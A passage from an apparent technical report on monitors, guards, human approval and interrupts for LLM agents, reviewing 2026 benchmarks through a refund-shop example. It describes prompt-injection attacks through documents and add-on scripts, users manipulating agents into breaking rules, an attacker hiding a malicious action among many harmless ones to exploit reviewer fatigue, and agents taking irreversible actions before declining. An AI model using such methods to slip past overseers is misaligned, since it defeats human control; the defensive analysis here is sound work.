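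A builder can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the response into each rule, as AgentSpec does. Whoever writes the identity rule already knows that the planner should verify the customer, so no program has to infer this from a severity score. Severity is more useful for problems that no specific rule covers.

NEXUS can also respond differently because of earlier denials. In one example, it blocks three identical file deletions and then requires confirmation before the agent reads a sensitive file, which it would otherwise have allowed. The shop could similarly count the planner's attempts at forbidden refunds and send the case to a person sooner after several.

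### Repairing damage already done

Once a harmful action has taken effect, it is too late to block it. A rollback can undo some actions, such as a file edit or a change to an order's status, by restoring a saved copy of the earlier state. Restoring a copy can't reverse a payment, so the shop would need a new action to offset it, such as asking the bank to recall the money. After a rollback, the monitor should keep the record of the failed action, because a planner that restarts without it may repeat the action. If a false assumption caused the action, the monitor should also have the planner make a new plan.

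*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) is a system for repairs of this kind. Each rule names a tool, describes the damage to look for and gives instructions for repairing it. A rule for the shop could look like this:

```
rule @refund_to_wrong_account
trigger issue_refund
check
    the refund went to an account that did not pay for the order
remediate
    ask the bank to recall the payment,
    then confirm that the money has come back
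end
```

After every call to the refund tool, the agent inspects the payment record and decides whether the description under `check` is true. If it is, the agent uses its own tools to follow the repair instructions, first containing the damage and then restoring a safe state. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a second rule that blocks later plans likely to cause the same damage.

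Both the check and the instructions are in ordinary language, so the rules are easy to write but depend on the agent's judgement. A planner that misread the payment record before the refund may misread it again during the check. The shop could reduce this risk by having code compare the account numbers.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 in three settings. In simulated household tasks, the agent detected all 143 incidents and repaired over 90% of them. In browser tasks, it detected 44 of 47 and repaired 43. In coding tasks, the researchers treated only 122 of 567 incidents (22%) as repairable, and the agent repaired all 122. It could not undo most of the others, such as posting a sensitive file online.

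The written instructions helped. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and left the agent to devise its own repair, success fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in the household tasks and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser. The first browser percentage seems to be out of the 44 detected incidents and the second out of all 47. If both are calculated out of 47, the fall is from 91% to 77%, which is still large.

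The checks also slowed harmless work. Safe household tasks took 40 seconds instead of 27, and safe browser tasks took 91 seconds instead of 65. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but this test was limited because Xiao and colleagues had written the rules from the benchmark's own risk categories and the agent completed only 8 of the 35 safe browser tasks.

Ending the task makes sense after a robot pours coffee on a television, but in the shop, where the agent first paid the wrong account, it would leave the customer without her refund. Once the mistaken payment has been corrected, the monitor should send her original request to a person.

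### Passing the case to a stronger model

A stronger model can help when the planner has the facts but keeps drawing the wrong conclusion from them, though not when a fact is missing, such as a code the customer hasn't entered. In Shaikh's test on programming problems, the stronger model solved only 56% of those the weaker one had failed, so the shop should allow one handover and then turn to a person.

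The new, stronger model needs the customer's request, the confirmed facts and a list of completed actions. It may also need the earlier conversation, but the monitor should mark the first planner's conclusions as unconfirmed. Otherwise, if that planner wrote that the parcel was lost, the new model might accept the claim without opening the courier's record.

### Asking a person

An employee who receives only "Approve refund?" has to reopen the case or guess. The request should include the amount, the order, the receiving account and the rule that fired. It should also include the order and courier records themselves, separate from the planner's argument for the refund, because a fluent argument can hide a missing fact. The employee should be able to approve, refuse, change the amount or ask for more information.

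In LeanGuard's design, each approval works only once and for one exact action. It covers the action's arguments, the details shown to the person and the current state of the relevant records. The planner cannot use approval for an £80 refund to pay £90 or to pay £80 twice. If a colleague refunds the order by hand while the request is waiting, the record changes and the approval no longer applies.

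This protection depends on how the system obtains the approval. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model read the conversation and simulated the customer's confirmation screen. It sometimes produced faulty approvals, including one that ignored the customer's limit on a payment. Having the customer press a button that displays the exact refund would be safer than having a model interpret "yes, that sounds fine" as approval.

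When an employee refuses a call, the refusal should also cover other calls that would have the same effect. If the employee refuses a refund, the planner receives the reason and can suggest something else, such as sending a replacement parcel. The monitor should reject a reworded request for the same refund unless new evidence arrives.

If nobody answers by the deadline, the shop shouldn't treat silence as approval for a payment. The monitor can pass the request to a second employee, notify the customer of the delay, and eventually end the run but leave the case open. For a minor action that is easy to reverse, such as placing a temporary hold on an order, it may be better to let the agent proceed without an answer.

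When nobody is available to approve anything, an enforced check can block harmless work as well as attacks. Sankar and colleagues' second benchmark, DTap, tests whether malicious instructions can mislead an agent. The team let agents read records but gave them no permission to change any, and no way to obtain it. Outside the medical tasks, where the guard also blocked patient registration, direct attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time instead of 59.9%. Success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required a change, success on them stayed at 75%.

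### Saving and resuming a paused run

An employee may answer in a minute or the next morning, so the run needs to survive a server restart. Turan (2026) notes in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that agent frameworks already have functions for the pause itself, such as LangGraph's `interrupt()`.

LangGraph builders divide an agent's work into steps called nodes. When a node calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves the run's state under an identifier, if the builder has attached storage, and returns a message such as the proposed refund. The surrounding program can then show the message to an employee. When the employee answers, the program resumes the run with the same identifier and passes in the answer.

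In versions from 2025, LangGraph resumes a paused node from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If the node emails a customer and then pauses for approval, the customer gets the email twice. Putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node prevents the repetition.

The saved state should include the conversation, the confirmed facts, the pending call and the denial counts. It also needs a reliable record of which actions have already run. LeanGuard records a reservation before each call, then records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. A single-use action counts as used as soon as it is reserved.

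If the server crashes before the bank's reply arrives, the resumed run finds a reservation with no known outcome. LeanGuard does not retry such a call automatically, but the shop still has to find out whether the payment went through. It can have code search the payment ledger for the order number and call an employee only if the search is inconclusive.

The monitor should run every rule again when it resumes a case, even after an approval. Overnight, the customer may have cancelled her request, or the fraud team may have frozen the account.

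### The limits of reviewers' attention

In practice, the same few people handle all the reviews, so each review leaves them less time for the others. The cost-ratio threshold doesn't account for this, because it considers each review separately and assumes that its burden is fixed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for the point at which agents produce more work than people can properly examine. Reviewers who get repeated requests can then start approving them by reflex, and this may go unnoticed until a serious error gets through.

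Turan models this for a coding agent with 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The first calculation ignored reviewer fatigue and set the penalty at 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed catastrophe. The policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost every action to a person.

Turan then assumed that the reviewer gets worse with each review beyond a certain capacity:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

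Here $r$ is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of actions that the guard should send to this reviewer and how many dangerous actions get through.

| Capacity | Best share to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the guard sends everything |
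|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the guard sends more actions to the reviewer, a shape known as an *inverted U*. Turan states that this result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing people. The formula assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, even after a break.

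The best shares of 64% to 72% do not apply to ordinary work either. About two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, while most refund requests are legitimate, so the shop's best share would probably be much lower. Turan also measured disagreement about risk using three language-model personas instead of human judges. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

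According to Turan, a study of real reviewers would give what may be the first measured fatigue curve for approving agents' actions. A decline from fatigue is plausible, but its size and speed in this job are not yet known.

In the model, an attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends 26%, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on the shop by opening dozens of trivial disputes before making the fraudulent claim. Limiting review requests per customer would help, as long as the fraudster could not easily open new accounts.

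When there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, the shop should rank them by expected loss. Assuming the shop would lose the whole amount of a wrong refund, an £80 refund with a confidence of 0.55 has an expected loss of £36, a £200 refund at 0.90 has one of £20, and a £30 refund at 0.50 has one of £15. Each exceeds the £10 cost of a review, but an employee with time for only one should take the £80 case. Ranking by confidence alone, lowest first, would put the £30 refund at the top. Cases near a deadline may need to move up the list.

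*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to keep reviewers attentive. Employers can rotate people between tasks, remove targets for the number of cases they process, and keep decisions away from anyone who benefits from approval. They can also track how approval rates change as people tire, though a rising rate doesn't by itself show fatigue, because later cases may be better.

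The shop can measure how well reviewers catch bad refunds more clearly by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 bad refunds early in their shifts but only 12 of 20 near the end, the shop has good reason to shorten the shifts or send fewer cases. It can also use the measured rates in the threshold formula.

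## Comparing enforced rules with prompting alone

Suppose refunds to unverified customers stop after the shop adds its identity rule. The block may be the reason, but the shop may also have rewritten its prompt or switched to a better planner that month. Each denial also gave the planner information that it might have acted on without being blocked. To learn what enforcement contributes, the shop has to compare versions of the agent that differ only in whether a check can stop a call.

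### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Each version needs the same model, tasks and limits on tokens, tool calls and time. The limits matter because a planner tries again when a rule blocks it. If only the guarded planner has extra calls, it may do better because it gets more attempts.

A denial that reads "this customer has not entered the code" stops the refund and also gives the planner the reason. The second effect is easier to overlook. The shop can separate the two by testing four versions.

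| Version | Rule in the prompt | Planner sees the result of the check | Check can stop the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No | No | No |
| Instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Advisory check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforced check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the advisory check does better than the instruction alone, the information helped, and any further improvement from the enforced check comes from the veto. This comparison is valid only if both checks send the planner the same message. When an action is irreversible, the advisory check must also send the message before the action happens. For example, a warning about a refund is useless after the bank has paid, so a fair advisory check would pause the refund, show the warning, and let the call through if the planner repeats it.

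The shop also needs to count violations, such as refunds to unverified customers, separately from completed tasks, such as refunds to customers entitled to them. Blocking every refund would prevent those violations, but entitled customers wouldn't get their money.

### The same checks with and without a veto

A study of software repair comes close to this design. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, built an agent that reproduces a bug, finds the code likely to be at fault, writes a patch and tests it. Three checks control the movement between these stages:

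- **Location.** A program uses the error log from the failing test to rank pieces of code, and confines the planner's patches to the top three.
- **Compilation.** A patch must apply cleanly to the files and compile before any test runs.
- **Target tests.** A patch must pass the tests that reproduce the bug before the full test suite runs. If patches keep failing, the program sends the agent back to look for the fault elsewhere.

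All three checks run as ordinary code. But on the benchmark used for the comparison, a language model writes the reproduction tests from the bug report, so the last check can enforce the model's misreading of the report.

The advisory version ran the same checks as the enforced version and added the results to the planner's context, but never blocked a stage. Both versions used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same prompts and had 45 minutes and 56 tool calls for each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Over three runs, the enforced version solved an average of 81.0% of tasks and the advisory version 72.7%. The gap was 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 11.1.

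An agent with none of the checks solved 68.3%. Showing the planner the check results added 4.4 points, and enforcing the checks added another 8.3. Enforcement also cost less, at about $0.01 per task compared with $0.034 for the advisory version.

Because both versions attempted the same tasks, Meng and colleagues could also compare them task by task. They counted a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The two versions had the same result on 247 tasks, so those tasks favor neither. Of the other 53, the enforced version alone solved 42 and the advisory version alone solved 11. If enforcement made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 53 tasks, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 44,000 comparisons (*McNemar's test*).

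Enforcement may have done harm on the 11 tasks that only the advisory version solved, perhaps by confining the planner to the wrong three pieces of code, though some of these results may be due to luck.

One of the paper's examples shows how a planner can waste its budget when nothing redirects it. A test failed because a date was in Greenwich time instead of Los Angeles time. The agent without checks searched the log for the word "Exception", opened an unrelated file and made 19 failed attempts to patch it. The full system followed the error log to the relevant settings and fixed the bug with one patch. The example compares the full system only with an agent that had no checks, so it doesn't show what the planner would have done if it had received the same evidence as advice.

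Enforcement in this study also covers more than blocking actions. The program determines where the planner may edit, when the resource-intensive tests run and when to abandon a theory about the fault. Meng and colleagues switched off all these constraints together, so one of them could account for most of the 8.3-point gap. The tasks also suit the method, because SWE-bench Lite contains only bugs that a small change to one file can fix. The gap could be different with another model or with bugs spread over many files.

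With the same model and budget, mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that leaves the planner in charge, solved 66.3% of the tasks, 14.7 points below the enforced version. This comparison makes enforcement look better, but it is less careful because the two systems also differ in their prompts, their tools and the evidence they collect.

The study measures completed tasks and sets no policy for agents to violate. A bad patch does no lasting harm in a test environment, so the checks help by steering the planner away from useless work. A patch that passes every test may still be a poor fix. Two of the researchers read 100 such patches from four benchmarks and judged 78 correct and 12 too narrow to be general repairs. They could not decide about the other 10.

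### Policies in the prompt and in code

For policies, the closest match to the shop's problem is *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). It used simulations to test plain-code guards on an airline agent from τ²-bench, a car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. The full policy was in the prompt whether or not the guards were on. Most of the guards compared a call's arguments with stored data. For example, one checked that the passenger who wanted to cancel a ticket owned it.

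To count violations without guards, the team ran the same checks silently and recorded each call that they would have rejected.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success, prompt and guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

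In another 50 medical tasks, simulated users tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, and it did so in 62% of runs.

With the guards on, the paper reports a violation rate of 0% throughout. Any planner would get the same result, because the guards reject exactly the calls that the study counts as violations. The figure doesn't measure whether the guards express the policy correctly. The unguarded rates are real measurements, but some checks needed an extra fact, such as the user's identity. In those cases, the software paused the agent and prompted it for that fact before letting the original call proceed. If the agent couldn't supply it, the run counted as unsafe even though the call may have been harmless.

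The results on completed tasks are weaker. The gains are statistically significant for the car and medical assistants (p < 0.01) but not for either airline comparison (p = 0.18 and p = 1.00). In the medical tasks, the guarded agent did little better than an agent with the benchmark's original, more general tools, which succeeded in 64% of tasks (p = 0.27). Sankar and colleagues' guard, LeanGuard, slightly lowered success on τ²-bench, so coded rules do not reliably raise success. They seem to lower it only slightly, if at all, when they match the policy closely.

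After reading the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that guards might raise success by helping agents recover from forbidden calls. Without a guard, an agent that makes such a call often finishes with the wrong result. A guard blocks the call and returns an explanation of which rule it broke, so the planner can look for an allowed way to do the job. If so, part of the improvement comes from the explanation. The study doesn't show how much, because it had no advisory version that gave the explanation without blocking the call. Some guarded tools also required extra arguments, such as the passenger's ID for a cancellation, and having to supply the ID may prompt the planner to check it.

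In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. Under their policy, an agent can use information from a document, web page or tool result, but these sources cannot authorise actions. For example, if a downloaded guide describes an outside address as the "audit" address, the agent may read the guide but may not send company reports there. AIRGuard translates each proposed call into a standard description of the action, its target, its effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy permits the action. For sensitive actions, it also estimates the risk, and the design includes a language model for this step. A low risk estimate cannot authorise an action that the task did not.

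The main test had 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones, in areas such as finance, law and file management. The team used GPT-5.4-mini as the planner and ran the test with no defence, with the policy only in the prompt, and with the full guard.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Enforced by AIRGuard | 4% | 75% |

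Out of 100 attacks, the prompt stopped five more than no defence did, a difference small enough to be chance. Enforcement stopped 13 more than the prompt, which is much harder to explain by chance, but it reduced useful work by 11 percentage points. Unlike the prompt-only version, the full guard also tracks which sources to trust, so part of its advantage may come from better information.

Which version is better depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious and the rates in the table hold. Among 100,000 requests, enforcement would stop 13 more attacks than the prompt alone but leave about 11,000 more legitimate tasks unfinished, or about 845 for each additional attack stopped. A bank might accept this to prevent large thefts, but the refund shop would not if each attack cost £80 and each unfinished task left a customer waiting for a person.

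The drop in task completion also depends on the kind of task. On AgentTrap, a benchmark of attacks hidden in add-on skills and scripts, AIRGuard cut attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 88% to 84%. On the test with finance and legal tasks, the same model's completion rate fell from 90% to 72%, and attack success fell from 7% to 1%. Qin and colleagues tested a prompt alone on just one model and one benchmark, so their results don't show how much it would have helped Sonnet.

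Stopping an attack can also leave the user's task unfinished. In one AgentTrap case, an agent had to update a presentation using a helper script that would secretly insert a hidden note. AIRGuard blocked the script, which prevented the attack. The agent then reported that it could not complete the task, so the user did not get an updated presentation.

### When the guard is another model

A guardrail can be separate from the planner and still rely on a language model's judgement. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three guardrails as rule-based, but all of them run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before a tool call runs, one guardrail checks its arguments, another looks for a required call that the planner skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If the planner fails a check, it gets an explanation and up to two retries. If those also fail, the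 guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, scheduling and customer service. In almost a third, a tool returns an error, incomplete data, hidden instructions or some other difficulty. An agent succeeds only if both its tool calls and its final answer are right. The team tested six models, all since overtaken, and compared the guardrails with safety instructions in the prompt. These are the changes in percentage points for four of the models:

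| Model | Safety instructions | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The guardrails worked better than the instructions on all six models. The instructions barely helped the strongest models but gave DeepSeek-V3.2 most of the benefit that the guardrails did. The models' mistakes may explain this. About a quarter of DeepSeek's failures involved choosing the wrong tool, which general advice can help with. The strongest models more often left out a necessary call, such as checking for clashes before creating a meeting. A guard can flag that specific omission when the planner tries to create the meeting.

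This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the guarded agent also received specific comments on each call from a second model, while the prompted agent received only general advice and no extra computation. Comments without a veto might have worked just as well. The second model, Sonnet 4.5, also helped create the scenarios and judged the results. If its outputs favour certain calls for a task, the guard would push agents towards the behaviour that the judge rewards. People approved every scenario and agreed with the judge on 56 of 60 sampled results, so such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

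Naik and colleagues found that, for Claude Opus 4.5 in one agent framework, 30 of 151 failures became successes with the guardrails and 2 of 429 successes became failures. They did not do a second run without guardrails, so it is unclear how many of the 30 failures an ordinary retry would have fixed.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of guards that are models. Its test uses simulated business systems with ten types of policy, such as limits on amounts and bans on opening another person's records. In every violating case, the agent uses a tool that the policy permits but breaks a condition, for example by transferring $700 when the limit is $500, so a list of allowed tools would not catch any of these violations.

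The planner was Claude Sonnet 5. One version had the policy in its prompt and no guard. In the other versions, only a separate guard received the policy, and it judged each proposed call. The main test had 535 episodes designed to produce a violation and 535 harmless ones.

| Protection | Violating episodes that got through | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0% |
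| Policy in the prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard trained on similar cases | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The 98.5% figure is high because the team built the test from requests that had led a planner without the policy to break it. The fall to 14.8% is still impressive for a few sentences in a prompt. GPT-6-luna did worse as a guard than the prompt on both measures. Haiku did better than the prompt on both, but in a repeat of the test on less familiar scenarios, it let through 14.5% of violations, compared with 13.2% for the prompt.

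The trained guard, a version of Qwen3-14B, was the only one that beat the prompt on both measures in both tests. Before training, the same model flagged 97% of violating calls, but only a "block" verdict stopped a call. Milder verdicts, such as "verify" and "modify", were in effect advisory. Because the model often chose these, almost 20% of violating episodes got through.

Shang and colleagues did not test a prompt and a guard together. The prompt and Haiku together would let through about 1.5% of violations if their errors were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because models tend to share errors. Their refusals would also add up, affecting as many as 14% of harmless episodes.

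The study did not compare these guards with complete coded checks either, although the team used coded checks to verify the test's labels. Code that compares $700 with a limit of $500 would not miss 8% of such transfers. Shang and colleagues recommend model guards for policies that nobody has turned into code, and accept that builders can use code directly where it exists. They also did not measure whether the agents finished their tasks, and an agent may still fail a task when the guard lets its harmless calls through.

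These results suggest that a guard is not reliable just because it is external. A guard that reads stored values with code removes the model's judgement from the decision, but one that is itself a model adds a second judgement, which may be better or worse than the first.

### How well agents stop themselves

An instruction such as "stop if something is wrong" depends on the planner's ability to notice the problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the agent should carry it out. The other is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail, a tool that fails or two records that disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

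An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random regardless of content can expect at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. An agent also loses the pair if it fails to act on the sound task, so a score of 50% does not mean that it acted wrongly on half of the altered tasks.

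Code searches the record for actions that change something, and a language model judges whether the final message amounts to a refusal. Together, these checks catch agents that act first and decline afterwards. In one example, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight and then finds that no suitable seat exists, so the user is left without a flight even though the agent accurately reports that the rebooking failed.

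A coded rule could prevent this by blocking the cancellation until the system holds a replacement seat. Code can also easily detect missing details and failed tools. Other changes in the benchmark, such as an ambiguous request, have no obvious test that code could run, so the builder still depends on a model or a person to detect them.

Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 did cut runs with violations from 52% to 20% in Hong and colleagues' airline tests, but those agents had a written rule to follow, while the agents in AgentAbstain often had to detect a problem that no instruction named. A better model may follow the shop's identity rule more faithfully and still miss a contradiction in an order record.

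### What prompting does well

An instruction uses a few tokens and takes minutes to write, while a guard needs access to every action before it happens. Qin and colleagues note that some agent frameworks hide actions inside tool servers or run generated code where a guard cannot inspect it, so a builder would have to restructure the system first. If a small business uses an agent to draft replies for a person to send, an instruction may be all the protection the agent needs.

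Prompting also takes effect before the planner commits to a course of action. If the prompt states that the airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours, the planner can tell the passenger at once. Otherwise, it may collect the booking number, confirm the cancellation with the passenger and promise a refund before the guard denies the cancellation. The guard prevents the violation in both cases, but the conversation goes better when the rule is in the prompt.

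Code also can't check some requirements. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from the three workplaces and judged that code could enforce 93, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for all but five of those 93. The 33 that code could not enforce included using a neutral tone, not stating unsupported facts and not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Developers can put such rules in the prompt, have a model enforce them, or substitute a stricter rule that code can check. For example, the airline could unlock the compensation tool only after the customer types "compensation", but it would then turn away a passenger who writes "I want something for my trouble".

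The benefit of a prompt depends on the model and the wording. Prompting removed most violations by Sonnet 5, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points and barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that stating the costs of an error improved one model's decisions about asking for help far more than another's. A builder who changes the planner should therefore measure an instruction's effect again, as with a confidence threshold.

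An instruction in the prompt is still useful when code enforces the same rule. Removing it would shorten the prompt, and models follow instructions better when there are fewer of them. But the planner would then learn the rule only when a call is blocked, which wastes the call and may break a promise to the customer. Hong and colleagues kept the full policy in the prompt throughout, so their results don't show whether removing the instruction would help. The shop can test this on its own agent by removing the sentence about identity checks from half of its test conversations while leaving the block in place. No unverified customer would get a refund in either half, so the shop should compare the number of denials and the share of entitled customers who are paid.

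## Testing whether interruptions do more harm than good

An interrupt can rescue a refund conversation that is heading for the wrong outcome, but it can also spoil one that is going well. The change in the overall success rate shows only the difference between these two effects. To measure each effect separately, the shop has to run every test case with and without the interrupt layer and compare the results case by case.

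### The condition for a net gain

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, call a task a *recovery* if it fails with the layer off and succeeds with it on, and a *disruption* if the reverse happens. Let $f$ be the failure rate with the layer off. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is then

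$$\Delta = f\,r - (1-f)\,d$$

This is positive only if

$$f > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent used Qwen-3-8B, a small model, and failed about 89% of the time. The interrupts recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. At those rates, interrupting raises the success rate only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time. This agent's failure rate was higher than that, and the predicted gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

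Suppose another agent fails only 30% of its tasks but has the same recovery and disruption rates. The change in its success rate is then 0.30 × 0.12 − 0.70 × 0.56 = −0.356, a loss of about 36 percentage points. The loss is larger for this agent because it succeeds more often, so interruptions have more successes to disrupt and fewer failures to recover.

The two rates would probably change along with the failure rate. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time may owe many of those successes to luck, and a lucky run could easily fail on a second attempt even without an interrupt. The pilot's disruption rate is also imprecise. The published percentages fit 150 runs with 16 successes, nine of which became failures. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, which would put the bar between about 73% and 87%.

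The formula also gives recoveries and disruptions equal weight. If a recovery saves the shop from a wrong £40 refund and a disruption only sends a sound case to a person, at a cost of £10, the bar becomes $10d/(40r + 10d)$. With the pilot's rates, it falls from 82% to 54%.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues then tested interrupts on three models and three benchmarks. Their critic was a very small model, trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from tasks it had not seen.

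The monitor interrupted when the critic's estimated probability of failure was above 0.6, up to three times per run. It either rolled back the latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and warned the agent that it would probably fail and should reconsider. The team tested both kinds of interruption with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

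| Benchmark and model | No interrupts | Rollback, original | Rollback, recalibrated | Warning, original | Warning, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
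| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA questions require web searches and other tools. No version of the interrupts raised success on either. Even with the least harmful version, MiniMax's success rate fell by about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The smaller losses on GAIA are uncertain because the test had only 30 tasks.

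On ALFWorld, the best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen with the original warning (p = 0.014). That p-value appears to be uncorrected, and correcting for the four versions tested would raise it to about 0.06. The paper's text also reports a 4.7-point gain from rollback on the full set of 202 tasks, but that figure comes from the pilot. The table shows a gain of at most 2.1 points on the full set.

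The full ALFWorld run is the study's only real test of whether the pilot can predict results, because the condition always fits the runs used to calculate its three rates. For Qwen, the pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. The agent failed 94% of the full set, and at that failure rate the pilot's recovery and disruption rates predict a gain of about 8 points.

### Why the interrupts did harm

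One HotPotQA question asks which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted and the agent began to search. The search triggered another interrupt, and the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer. On another question, the agent guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals. Three interrupts led it to look this up and correct its answer. In both runs, the interrupts led the agent to recheck its first answer, which helps only if that answer is wrong.

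Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption they observed occurred on a task the agent would have solved alone within its first two steps. They recommend not interrupting during those steps, and estimate that this saves two or three points on tasks with high success rates. However, waiting can also remove the benefit of interrupting. When they allowed interrupts on ALFWorld only late in the run, Qwen's success rate was 5.8% with warnings, the same as with no interrupts, and 4.3% with rollbacks.

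Repeated interrupts explain much of MiniMax's loss. The share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The critic was also less useful than its AUROC suggests. Its 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, so it may have learned to recognise hard tasks instead of bad runs, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with other predictors. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen solved 58 without interrupts, yet the critic interrupted 78 at least three times each. Those 78 must include at least 36 of the 58 solved tasks, so the critic raised false alarms on most of the tasks Qwen had solved without it.

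Random interrupts, made as often as the critic's, gave 49% success on HotPotQA, compared with 51% for the critic in the same test and 57% with no interrupts. The best threshold, 0.7, gave 54%. The study therefore shows that a high AUROC doesn't make interrupts safe, but it is weaker evidence about critics that can tell good runs from bad ones on the same task.

The poor results may have come as much from the response as from the trigger, because neither the rollback nor the warning identified a fault. Vasudev and colleagues also tried messages written by the agent's own model. With recalibrated warnings, these messages raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The printed template for them names no specific fault either. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a different test, in which specific feedback cut false blocks to 2.9%, less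 than a third of the rate with generic feedback. Specific feedback also raised task success to 22.1%, but success on unfamiliar tasks stayed near 2% whatever the feedback.

### How much an interrupt can gain

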